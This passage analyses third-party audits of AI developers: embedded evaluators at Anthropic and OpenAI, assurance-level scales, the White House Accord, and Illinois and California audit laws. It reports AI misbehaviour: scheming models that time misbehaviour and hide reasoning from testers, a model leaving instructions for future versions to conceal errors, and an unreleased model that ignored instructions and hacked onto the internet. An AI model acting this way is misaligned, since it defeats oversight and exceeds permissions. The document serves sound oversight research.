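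Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover. Anthropic did have a veto when METR reviewed its risk reports earlier in the year. METR has also said that its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of the work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

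METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms. Anthropic says that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.
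- Those in the second tier receive more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- In the third tier, evaluators have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

The approval rule in the first tier limits what readers can infer from a review. If SecureBio publishes a favourable one, readers will not know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one.

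Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to evaluate models, test them adversarially and check whether they behave as intended. It was in talks with Hugging Face as well. Reuters reports that all the partnerships except METR's are at an early stage.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's proposal on 12 September by promising evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

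Apollo's plan is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). Apollo will also receive relevant training data, test results, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that monitors flagged, and will talk to researchers who can explain it all.

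UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI decides who is on the list of pre-approved employees, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

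Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one engineer may be mistaken about what happened.

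But the rule hampers auditors most when they examine conduct that leaves no record, which is where interviews are most valuable. In an audit of a release gate, for example, if an engineer says that a launch preceded its approval, the auditors can look up both times in the logs and publish what they find. If a committee member says that a manager pressed her to approve, there may be no log, and the auditors would need the company to confirm in writing that its manager did this.

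METR has a narrower subject but more freedom in how it studies it. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities for the assessment, within the agreed access and safety arrangements, and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

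Goodfire will place researchers at OpenAI to study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help with monitoring and debugging. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that seems right.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI |
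|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Four claims about models that subvert control | One training run and the monitors (METR), model internals (Goodfire), gaps in alignment tests (Transluce) |
| Team and duration | Six people, no end date reported | Six people, four months | Not reported |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with colleagues | Employees OpenAI has approved; others on request | Differs by assessor |
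| Limits on information | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | What OpenAI considers each assessment to need |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question in public | Two reports; redactions of confidential information; attestation rule | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

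The four OpenAI agreements, as announced, cover assessments of models and safeguards, but not whether the company follows its own safety framework when it releases a model. A governance auditor could use the results of these assessments as evidence.

The agreements also fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's assessors, unlike employees, cannot read internal messages or talk to staff without asking permission. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements may well satisfy the White House accord but not the stronger promise made in September. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until his dismissal, called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance, but he also knows how such access worked in practice. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad,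 says that assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for safety claims. She may be right when the claim is about what training rewarded, since training data is better evidence of that than office messages. METR's placement at Anthropic comes much closer to what Altman described.

### Apollo's case for looking earlier

The agreements at OpenAI focus on training and internal use, where outsiders have rarely had much access. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) makes the case for such access. It argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers.

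Apollo argues that a scheming model must meet two conditions to escape detection. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing glaring while anyone can stop it. Its reasoning must also be obscure enough that testers cannot work out what it would do in other circumstances. If either condition fails, Apollo says, testers can find good evidence in the finished model. This is true of ideal testers, but real testers with a few days may still miss the evidence.

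Apollo's argument also depends on a finished model being able to meet both conditions, and the evidence for this is mixed. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that models increasingly recognise tests and that some reason strategically about how to respond to them. But METR's Frontier Risk Report found that the most advanced models of early 2026 still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which testers can read.

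The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training than afterwards. A bad tendency might grow sharply partway through training and then disappear from view, because the model has absorbed it or because further training has removed its visible signs. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but considers it likely. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge in the wild, so nobody has been able to test the premise directly.

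One finding gives modest support to testing models during training. UA.News reports that, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw the model begin to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Signs of concealment can therefore appear during training, though tests of the finished model might also have caught them. Apollo also argues that even a plausible benefit justifies the practice, since the work can run alongside training and need not delay a release. That seems reasonable if the access itself can be made safe. If a model hid its aims throughout training, neither testing it during training nor testing the finished model would reveal them.

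Why should outsiders do this work? Apollo says that developers look at training mainly to fix faults that hurt the product, under time pressure, and that specialists could pool their expertise across several companies. Its best reason is that even a careful developer cannot prove its conclusion to anyone else without disclosing secrets, whereas an outsider can inspect the secrets and publish only the conclusion. (Apollo intends to sell or supply such assessments itself, so it is not a neutral party.)

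Developers can open up gradually, beginning with tests of checkpoints, then letting outsiders inspect training data and also sharing a log of how staff responded to warning signs. The log would interest a governance auditor most. Suppose staff notice alarming reasoning in a model and add examples of nicer reasoning to its training. This may be sensible once, but doing it every time may teach the model to hide its reasoning. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much is too much, so an auditor could establish what staff did but would have no agreed criterion for judging it.

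A simpler argument for early access is that a model can do harm before its release, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. This argument does not depend on scheming, and it is stronger because such incidents have already happened.

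Neither argument shows that outsiders need to work on site. A developer can run Apollo's tests on its own checkpoints and send back the results, and it can share a redacted log of interventions. But training data is too valuable to send outside the company in bulk, so Apollo suggests that outsiders inspect it on machines the developer controls.

### How far embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners

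Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. In both cases, outsiders stay long enough to see ordinary business. But US bank examiners work for a public authority and have a legal right to examine a bank's affairs, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company chose to invite them.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, used the comparison with bank supervision to criticize Anthropic in comments published by Global Security Mag. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He is right about an audit of the entire company, but six people could examine every major release in a year and give a conclusion about those releases alone. A small team should claim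 less, and its size should grow with the capability of the models, as Krell suggests.

He also objects that giving auditors the same access as employees gives them as much material as employees have, so the team will spend most of its time keeping up and will leave something unreviewed. Some material will certainly go unreviewed, since Anthropic's own search for security incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, far more than six people could read. Whether that matters depends on how common the fault is and how the auditors choose what to read. If 1% of approvals are defective, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If one transcript in a million shows a serious incident, the auditors would need to check about three million for the same chance, which would require an automated search. They should write that search themselves or test the company's version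 on known cases, since Anthropic's first search missed some records.

Dependence on the host is harder to fix. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But the companies it assesses still give it access and free use of their models, and it could not do this work without access. Accenture is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

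Even independently funded evaluators can lose their objectivity over several months, as they get to know the people whose work they are judging and begin to share their assumptions about what is normal. In 2009, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, even though they had legal powers that METR lacks.

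Goodfire has a related conflict at OpenAI because it will help debug the training that it also reports on, and people who have helped to fix something are poorly placed to judge it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests independence but does not remove the conflict.

Evaluators can protect their independence by rotating staff, having a colleague who has never worked at the company review the conclusions, and refusing to assess controls they helped to build. The drawback of rotation is that newcomers do not yet know whom to ask. Rotation is probably unnecessary for Apollo's four months at OpenAI, but METR should plan for it at Anthropic if its team stays for years.

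## Levels of audit intensity

Audit intensity has five components: duration, breadth, depth of access, frequency and reliance on the company's own statements. METR and Apollo both have teams working inside an AI developer, but that alone does not show how thorough either audit will be.

### Five components of intensity

An audit can score high on one component and low on another. METR's pilot review of Anthropic lasted ten weeks, yet it relied on the company's brief answers for many assumptions. An auditor with an account on the deployment system could extract the records of a year's launches in an afternoon and take very little on trust. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies, mostly from a distance. Apollo will look closely at one company's training data, but only where it bears on four agreed claims. Monthly checks that each launch has a matching approval are frequent, but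 short and narrow.

The components of an audit affect one another's value. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra information helps little if testers have no time to read it, and that deeper access usually takes longer to use. It also argues that one kind of access does not replace another. For example, testers who can only question a model will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, even if they have seen all of its training data. The same holds for governance audits. Approval records leave out any pressure on the committee, and even twenty interviews will not reveal a launch that none of the interviewees knew about.

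### The four AI Assurance Levels

Insurers and customers would prefer a single grade to five separate ones. Brundage and colleagues combine the components into four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, auditors have more access, spend longer on the audit and trust the company less.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Estimated cost | Forecast of readiness, January 2026 |
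|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, some documents, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use | Decision records, safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
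| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, detailed logs | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal safety communications | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, model weights, hardware | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

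At AAL-1, auditors examine a single system. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and make limited attempts to break the safeguards. They read the documents the company provides and ask key staff who reports to whom. They can catch a dangerous capability that standard tests reveal, a safeguard that plainly fails, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. They cannot catch capabilities that take skill to elicit, staff who ignore the documents, systems nobody has mentioned, or deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

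An AAL-1 auditor checking the earlier claim that a developer applied its release gate to every model could report only that the gate exists and that the paperwork for one model looks complete. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this work an audit.

AAL-2 auditors use the company's documents for orientation but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, investigate whether the model deliberately underperforms, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and, in the areas they examine, staff who do not follow the policy.

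One example of a conclusion at this level is that staff followed the release gate "for this deployment", which is much narrower than the developer's claim about every model. AAL-2 auditors assume that the parts of the company they did not sample resemble the parts they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a launch that the company kept out of its records.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. The auditors review training runs, launches and exceptions to safety rules as managers decide on them. They also compare the company's total computing power with the runs it has disclosed. A large secret run would leave a gap, so if the auditors find none, they could conclude that no undisclosed run above an agreed size exists. Most attempts at concealment should fail at AAL-3. But the auditors still assume that their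 monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent, so someone convinced that the company would exploit any opening should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues also require that someone other than the company pay for an AAL-3 audit.

AAL-4 auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to deceive them. Several teams with no shared dependencies verify the same facts, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can collect a reward for revealing computing power that the company has not accounted for. The auditors might conclude, for example, that the company has kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Only wholly new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography, should defeat them. The idea comes from arms control, and no existing audit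 standard defines such a level.

### What the levels cost

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". It also lists costs beyond the fee, including the time of managers who negotiate the terms, lawyers who supervise disclosure and employees who sit for interviews. Some of these costs stay the same however small the review is, so even a modest review may be too expensive for a small developer. Companies can save money by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by doing an internal review first.

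If developers choose the audit level and pay for it, they may well choose the cheapest. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competing auditors will put speed and cost ahead of safety. Credit rating agencies set a precedent before the 2008 crash, when a bank that did not get the rating it wanted for a package of loans could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl is criticizing a plan for licensed private verifiers, but the argument also applies to assurance levels. A developer could buy an AAL-1 audit for $300,000 and advertise that independent auditors had examined its safety. Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its level, but this helps only if readers know how little the lowest level covers.

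### Progress since the forecasts

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. By then METR had published its Frontier Risk Report, which can fairly be called a partial AAL-2 audit. The report's length and METR's access to internal models and undisclosed incidents fit AAL-2, but METR relied on the companies' statements about how they had trained their models' written reasoning, which an AAL-2 auditor would try to verify.

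METR's placement at Anthropic has more of what AAL-2 requires, since governance is in scope and the team works inside the company's systems. It already meets one AAL-3 condition, because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it falls short of another, because Anthropic restricts METR's access to some categories of information. Access alone is not enough for AAL-2, so whether the placement reaches that level will depend on how much METR verifies for itself.

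Institutions are catching up more slowly. AAL-2 calls for accredited auditors. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organizations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Pilot audits may help answer that question. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, the think tank where he works, planned some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

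### Why audit the whole company

Breadth is the component on which Brundage and colleagues insist most, because of the four abstraction errors listed earlier, each of which they name.

Portfolio blindness is the failure to look beyond a developer's flagship product, which is often its best-behaved model. Auditors may overlook half-trained versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. To avoid this, they need an inventory of models that they can check against other records, such as those of computing use.

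Configuration drift happens when engineers change the settings around a tested model. Even small changes, such as lowering a monitoring threshold or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day, can alter the risk. A test result from the staging environment, where engineers try changes before release, is good evidence about the public system only if someone has confirmed that the two match.

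Non-compositional safety means that safe parts do not necessarily make a safe whole. Strong controls can also keep the overall risk low when a model has worrying abilities. Auditors who test only the parts can therefore be too lenient or too harsh.

Boundary mismatch is the error of judging a company's security by its well-defended public service when its model weights are exposed. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

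One proposal is for auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Evidence about governance helps them decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, they should be more skeptical of a safety report if its author is a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. Likewise, a company that cannot account for how it used its computing power either does not understand its own activities or is hiding something.

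This is a good argument for auditing whole companies eventually, but a weaker one against narrow audits today. An auditor can examine one release and say so without error, provided that neither the auditor, the company nor a journalist treats the finding as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues accept narrow audits on the condition that the conclusion states how the audited part relates to the whole company. Including that statement costs far less than a company-wide audit, though a careless reader could still draw the wrong inference.

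### Two other scales

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. These access levels are easy to confuse with the assurance levels because their names are similar.

- At AL1, testers can query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its written reasoning. The developer gives them basic information, such as yes-or-no statements about its own test results. They have at least 20 business days.
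- At AL2, they can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and see the probabilities behind its answers. They receive a detailed description of the developer's test methods and again have at least 20 business days.
- At AL3, they can inspect and change the model's internal workings, and they receive full internal test reports. They have more than 20 business days.

The paper matches these levels to three standards of access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but acknowledges that the code is open to interpretation. It suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when a launch depends on the results. Practice has sometimes fallen below all three. In 2025, for example, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

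Homewood and colleagues describe something closer to a governance audit, a review of whether a company follows its own safety framework. They sort evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show how it carries out those intentions. Operational sources, such as interviews and meetings that the reviewer attends, show what staff do day to day. Technical sources include system logs and the models themselves. They then offer three packages, which a company can mix.

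| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A short set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
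| Publication | The fact that a review took place | Overall result in public, summary for selected parties | Summary in public, detailed results for selected parties |
| If the company fails | No delay to any action | Delays until it complies in a few key areas | Delays until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

To illustrate the row on criteria, suppose a framework implies that a model's safety case must remain accurate after launch. A reviewer can assess that requirement as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to opinion. Alternatively, the company can first turn it into specific controls, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the list of threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls. The choice of evidence limits the choice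 of criteria, because organisation charts and board minutes will seldom show whether the meeting after a release took place.

### What counts as more intensive

Brundage and colleagues consider an audit more intensive if the company would find it harder to mislead the auditors. Charnock and colleagues' levels instead describe how deeply testers can access the model, so testers could have AL3 access without ever meeting a member of the safety committee. AL3 lets them alter the model's internal workings, which is of little use to a governance auditor, so it is mostly the wrong level of access to request for an audit of a release gate.

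Homewood and colleagues' scale also covers what happens after the review, which neither of the other scales grades. Under their comprehensive option, a bad result delays a launch. But the company can still exempt evidence it considers too sensitive, so a comprehensive review might let a dishonest company hide more than an AAL-3 audit would.

The scales also give auditors the same kinds of evidence at different levels. Homewood and colleagues include board minutes in their minimalist package, while auditors in Brundage and colleagues' scheme typically see governance decision records only from AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues make the raw scores a model gives to possible next words available at AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to them for AL3. The scales also differ in how long or how often auditors work. Charnock and colleagues barely lengthen the work between levels, Homewood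 and colleagues settle on a yearly review for both of their upper options, and Brundage and colleagues go from weeks of work to a permanent presence as the levels rise.

METR's pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows how much the choice of scale matters. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. That seems right, because METR relied on a checklist of written assurances and conducted only one staff interview.

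The review does not fit a single level on the access scale. METR worked mainly from documents, sample data and answers, so its model access would probably not reach AL1. But some of the internal evidence it received was more detailed than AL1 requires, and the ten weeks it had, about 50 business days, are long enough for AL3.

METR's review of Anthropic also doesn't match any single one of Homewood and colleagues' three options. METR, an evaluation firm, worked alone, an arrangement that none of the options includes. It saw some evidence from each tier, but little operational evidence. It assessed Anthropic's argument about risk instead of compliance with a framework, so the row on criteria does not apply. It published its findings in detail, which is more than the comprehensive option requires. But the review was a one-off pilot, and no launch is known to have depended on the outcome, both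 of which are features of the minimalist option.

An auditor who reported only "AAL-1" would have left out most of this. Audit reports should give the grade and a line on each of the five components, so that readers can see, for instance, that a low grade reflects heavy reliance on the company's word rather than a lack of time.

### How often to audit

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to how fast each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and release gates in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, launch or serious incident would prompt a separate review. Filters, tools and other settings can change within hours, so software would have to monitor them continuously and alert the auditors.

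All three speeds matter for a release gate. The rule about who must approve a launch may stay the same for a year, but each launch is another chance to break it, and an engineer can switch off an approved safeguard the day after. An auditor who visits once a year and checks only the current state of the controls could miss a long failure altogether. For example, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse filters would have fitted between two annual visits. A yearly audit of operating effectiveness could still have found the gap in the logs, but perhaps only after months of exposure.

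Homewood and colleagues warn of another drawback of fixed dates, which is that staff may behave better around the time of an expected review. If the review coincides with a launch, they point out, this becomes an advantage because people take the most care when the risk is highest. But companies will resist anything that might delay a release, and problems can grow unnoticed if no triggering event occurs for a long time. Ad hoc reviews are the weakest option because a company can schedule them when its records look good.

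Annual reviews seem too infrequent for a developer's internal use of AI agents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. It covers the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment, all of which can change whenever a company adopts a new model. Auditors could still review the board's oversight of safety once a year.

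### When a conclusion should expire

An auditor's conclusion that the release gate works can become false the next day, because it is about the present. A correct conclusion about a past event, such as that the committee approved a model 17 hours before its launch, remains true.

Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also list the changes big enough to require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certification until the review is done. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI model's abilities should require a new review.

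The arrangement also depends on whether the auditor learns of the change. An AAL-3 auditor would see it happen, but an AAL-1 auditor would have left months earlier and would have to rely on the company to report it. Conclusions at the lower levels therefore need a fixed expiry date as well.

The audit's conclusion about the release gate could sensibly expire after twelve months, or earlier if the company rewrites its safety framework, changes who can approve a launch, releases a model without approval or has a serious incident that the gate should have prevented. It is harder to say whether the conclusion should expire when the committee's chair is replaced. The written procedure would be the same, but the gate may stop working if it depended on the former chair's willingness to say no, so the auditor should at least interview the successor.

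## Who decides the form of an audit today

In most external audits today, the developer and the auditor agree on the form of the audit and write it into a contract. A legislature can require an audit and set some of its terms, and a regulator with investigative powers can choose its own method case by case. Scales such as the AI Assurance Levels are proposals that no developer has to use.

Who decides the form of an audit matters most when the auditor and the developer disagree. Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer launched a model without its safety committee's approval, and she wants to extract the deployment log herself. Under a contract, she can do so only if the developer has agreed. A statute might give her a right to the log. A regulator might order the developer to hand it over, or send inspectors to copy it.

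### Contracts and the White House Accord

The developer and the auditor agree by contract on the audit's questions, the auditor's access and the publication terms, and people who rely on the result have no say. A contract can give an auditor a great deal of access. METR's six researchers at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams because Anthropic chose to offer it. But Anthropic also designed the tiers that give other evaluators much less, and any developer can decline to renew an arrangement it regrets.

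The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves this system in place. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

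The Accord creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, as National Law Review points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not cover every large company in the field. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The words "operating as intended" require a test of operating effectiveness, not just a reading of policies. But the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends its release gate to cover only public products, an auditor could truthfully report that the gate operates as intended while employees use unapproved models. The Accord does not require the auditor to assess whether the gate's design is good enough. And because it allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, a company could arguably keep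 its commitment by hiring a firm to attack its monitoring software, without anyone examining how managers decide on a release.

The Accord does not define who counts as an auditor or what independence means, and Desai objects to this. Another critic who sells audits also wants rules for auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by competitors. Both critics stand to gain, since rules on qualifications would probably favour established assurance firms over nonprofits and newcomers.

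Their objection is still correct, as anyone who reads the page can confirm. National Law Review, a legal publication, lists the same gaps and others: the Accord has no testing method, no reporting requirements and no duty to publish the results. It calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, which is fair. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may yet fill the gaps, but they would then be writing the rules for their own auditors.

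The Accord leaves open whether the government should eventually turn its steps into law. Illinois had already done something of the kind.

### Illinois requires an audit

On 6 July 2026 (7 July in some accounts), the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Illinois modelled much of the law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires such audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

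The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts only on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold that MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes as deliberately narrow. A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of an audit, but it also exempts a small company whose model is dangerous.

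The auditor's criteria come partly from the legislature and partly from the developer. Each developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year, and the Act lists the topics it must address. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises these as catastrophic-risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from the internal use of models. Covering internal use is an advance, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released. A developer must address every topic, but it still writes most of the commitments the auditor will check, and it can keep them modest.

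The Act also sets rules on reporting, record retention, publication of the results and the auditor's access, so access will not be entirely voluntary for developers in Illinois. LegiScan's summary lists no duty to host auditors on the premises, so the choice between a documentation review and an on-site audit probably remains with whoever drafts the contract.

Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed, reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation and that private individuals cannot sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A single fine will not deter them much, but a published finding that a company broke its own safety rules might, because customers, insurers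 and other states' prosecutors can read it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the Act requires the developer to retain the verifier. California, not Illinois, wrote detailed rules about who that verifier can be.

### California regulates the auditors first

California now has laws on AI auditors, but none requires a developer to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which lets auditors with demonstrated expertise apply for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs). SB 813 does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

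Both laws concern "covered AI audits", which examine the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. This is close to an audit of safety governance. An earlier draft of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), instead defined the term as an assessment of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators thus shifted the law's focus from the model to the organisation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework would appear to qualify.

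From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what a registered auditor's report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation that supports them;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the developer has implemented and followed its internal safety standards, within the scope of the audit;
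- the limitations of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law.

The item on limitations is the most useful one here. An auditor who asked for the deployment log and did not get it must say so in the report, which makes it harder to pass off a light audit as a demanding one. But the law gives the auditor no right to the log. It also requires her to deliver the report to the developer but does not require anyone to publish it, so the public may see a press release about the audit without seeing the paragraph on its gaps.

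SB 813 likewise leaves the method to the auditor. An applicant for IVO status proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides whether they are good enough. A designated IVO reports to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods, governance and funding. These reports will help the state supervise IVOs, but legislators will learn little from them about any particular developer.

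Under SB 813, the only incentive to buy an audit is that it could be used in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Earlier versions went much further. One would have given developers a defence to liability if a designated body had certified the model, and a later one would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either would have created strong demand for certificates, especially for those from whichever body was easiest to satisfy.

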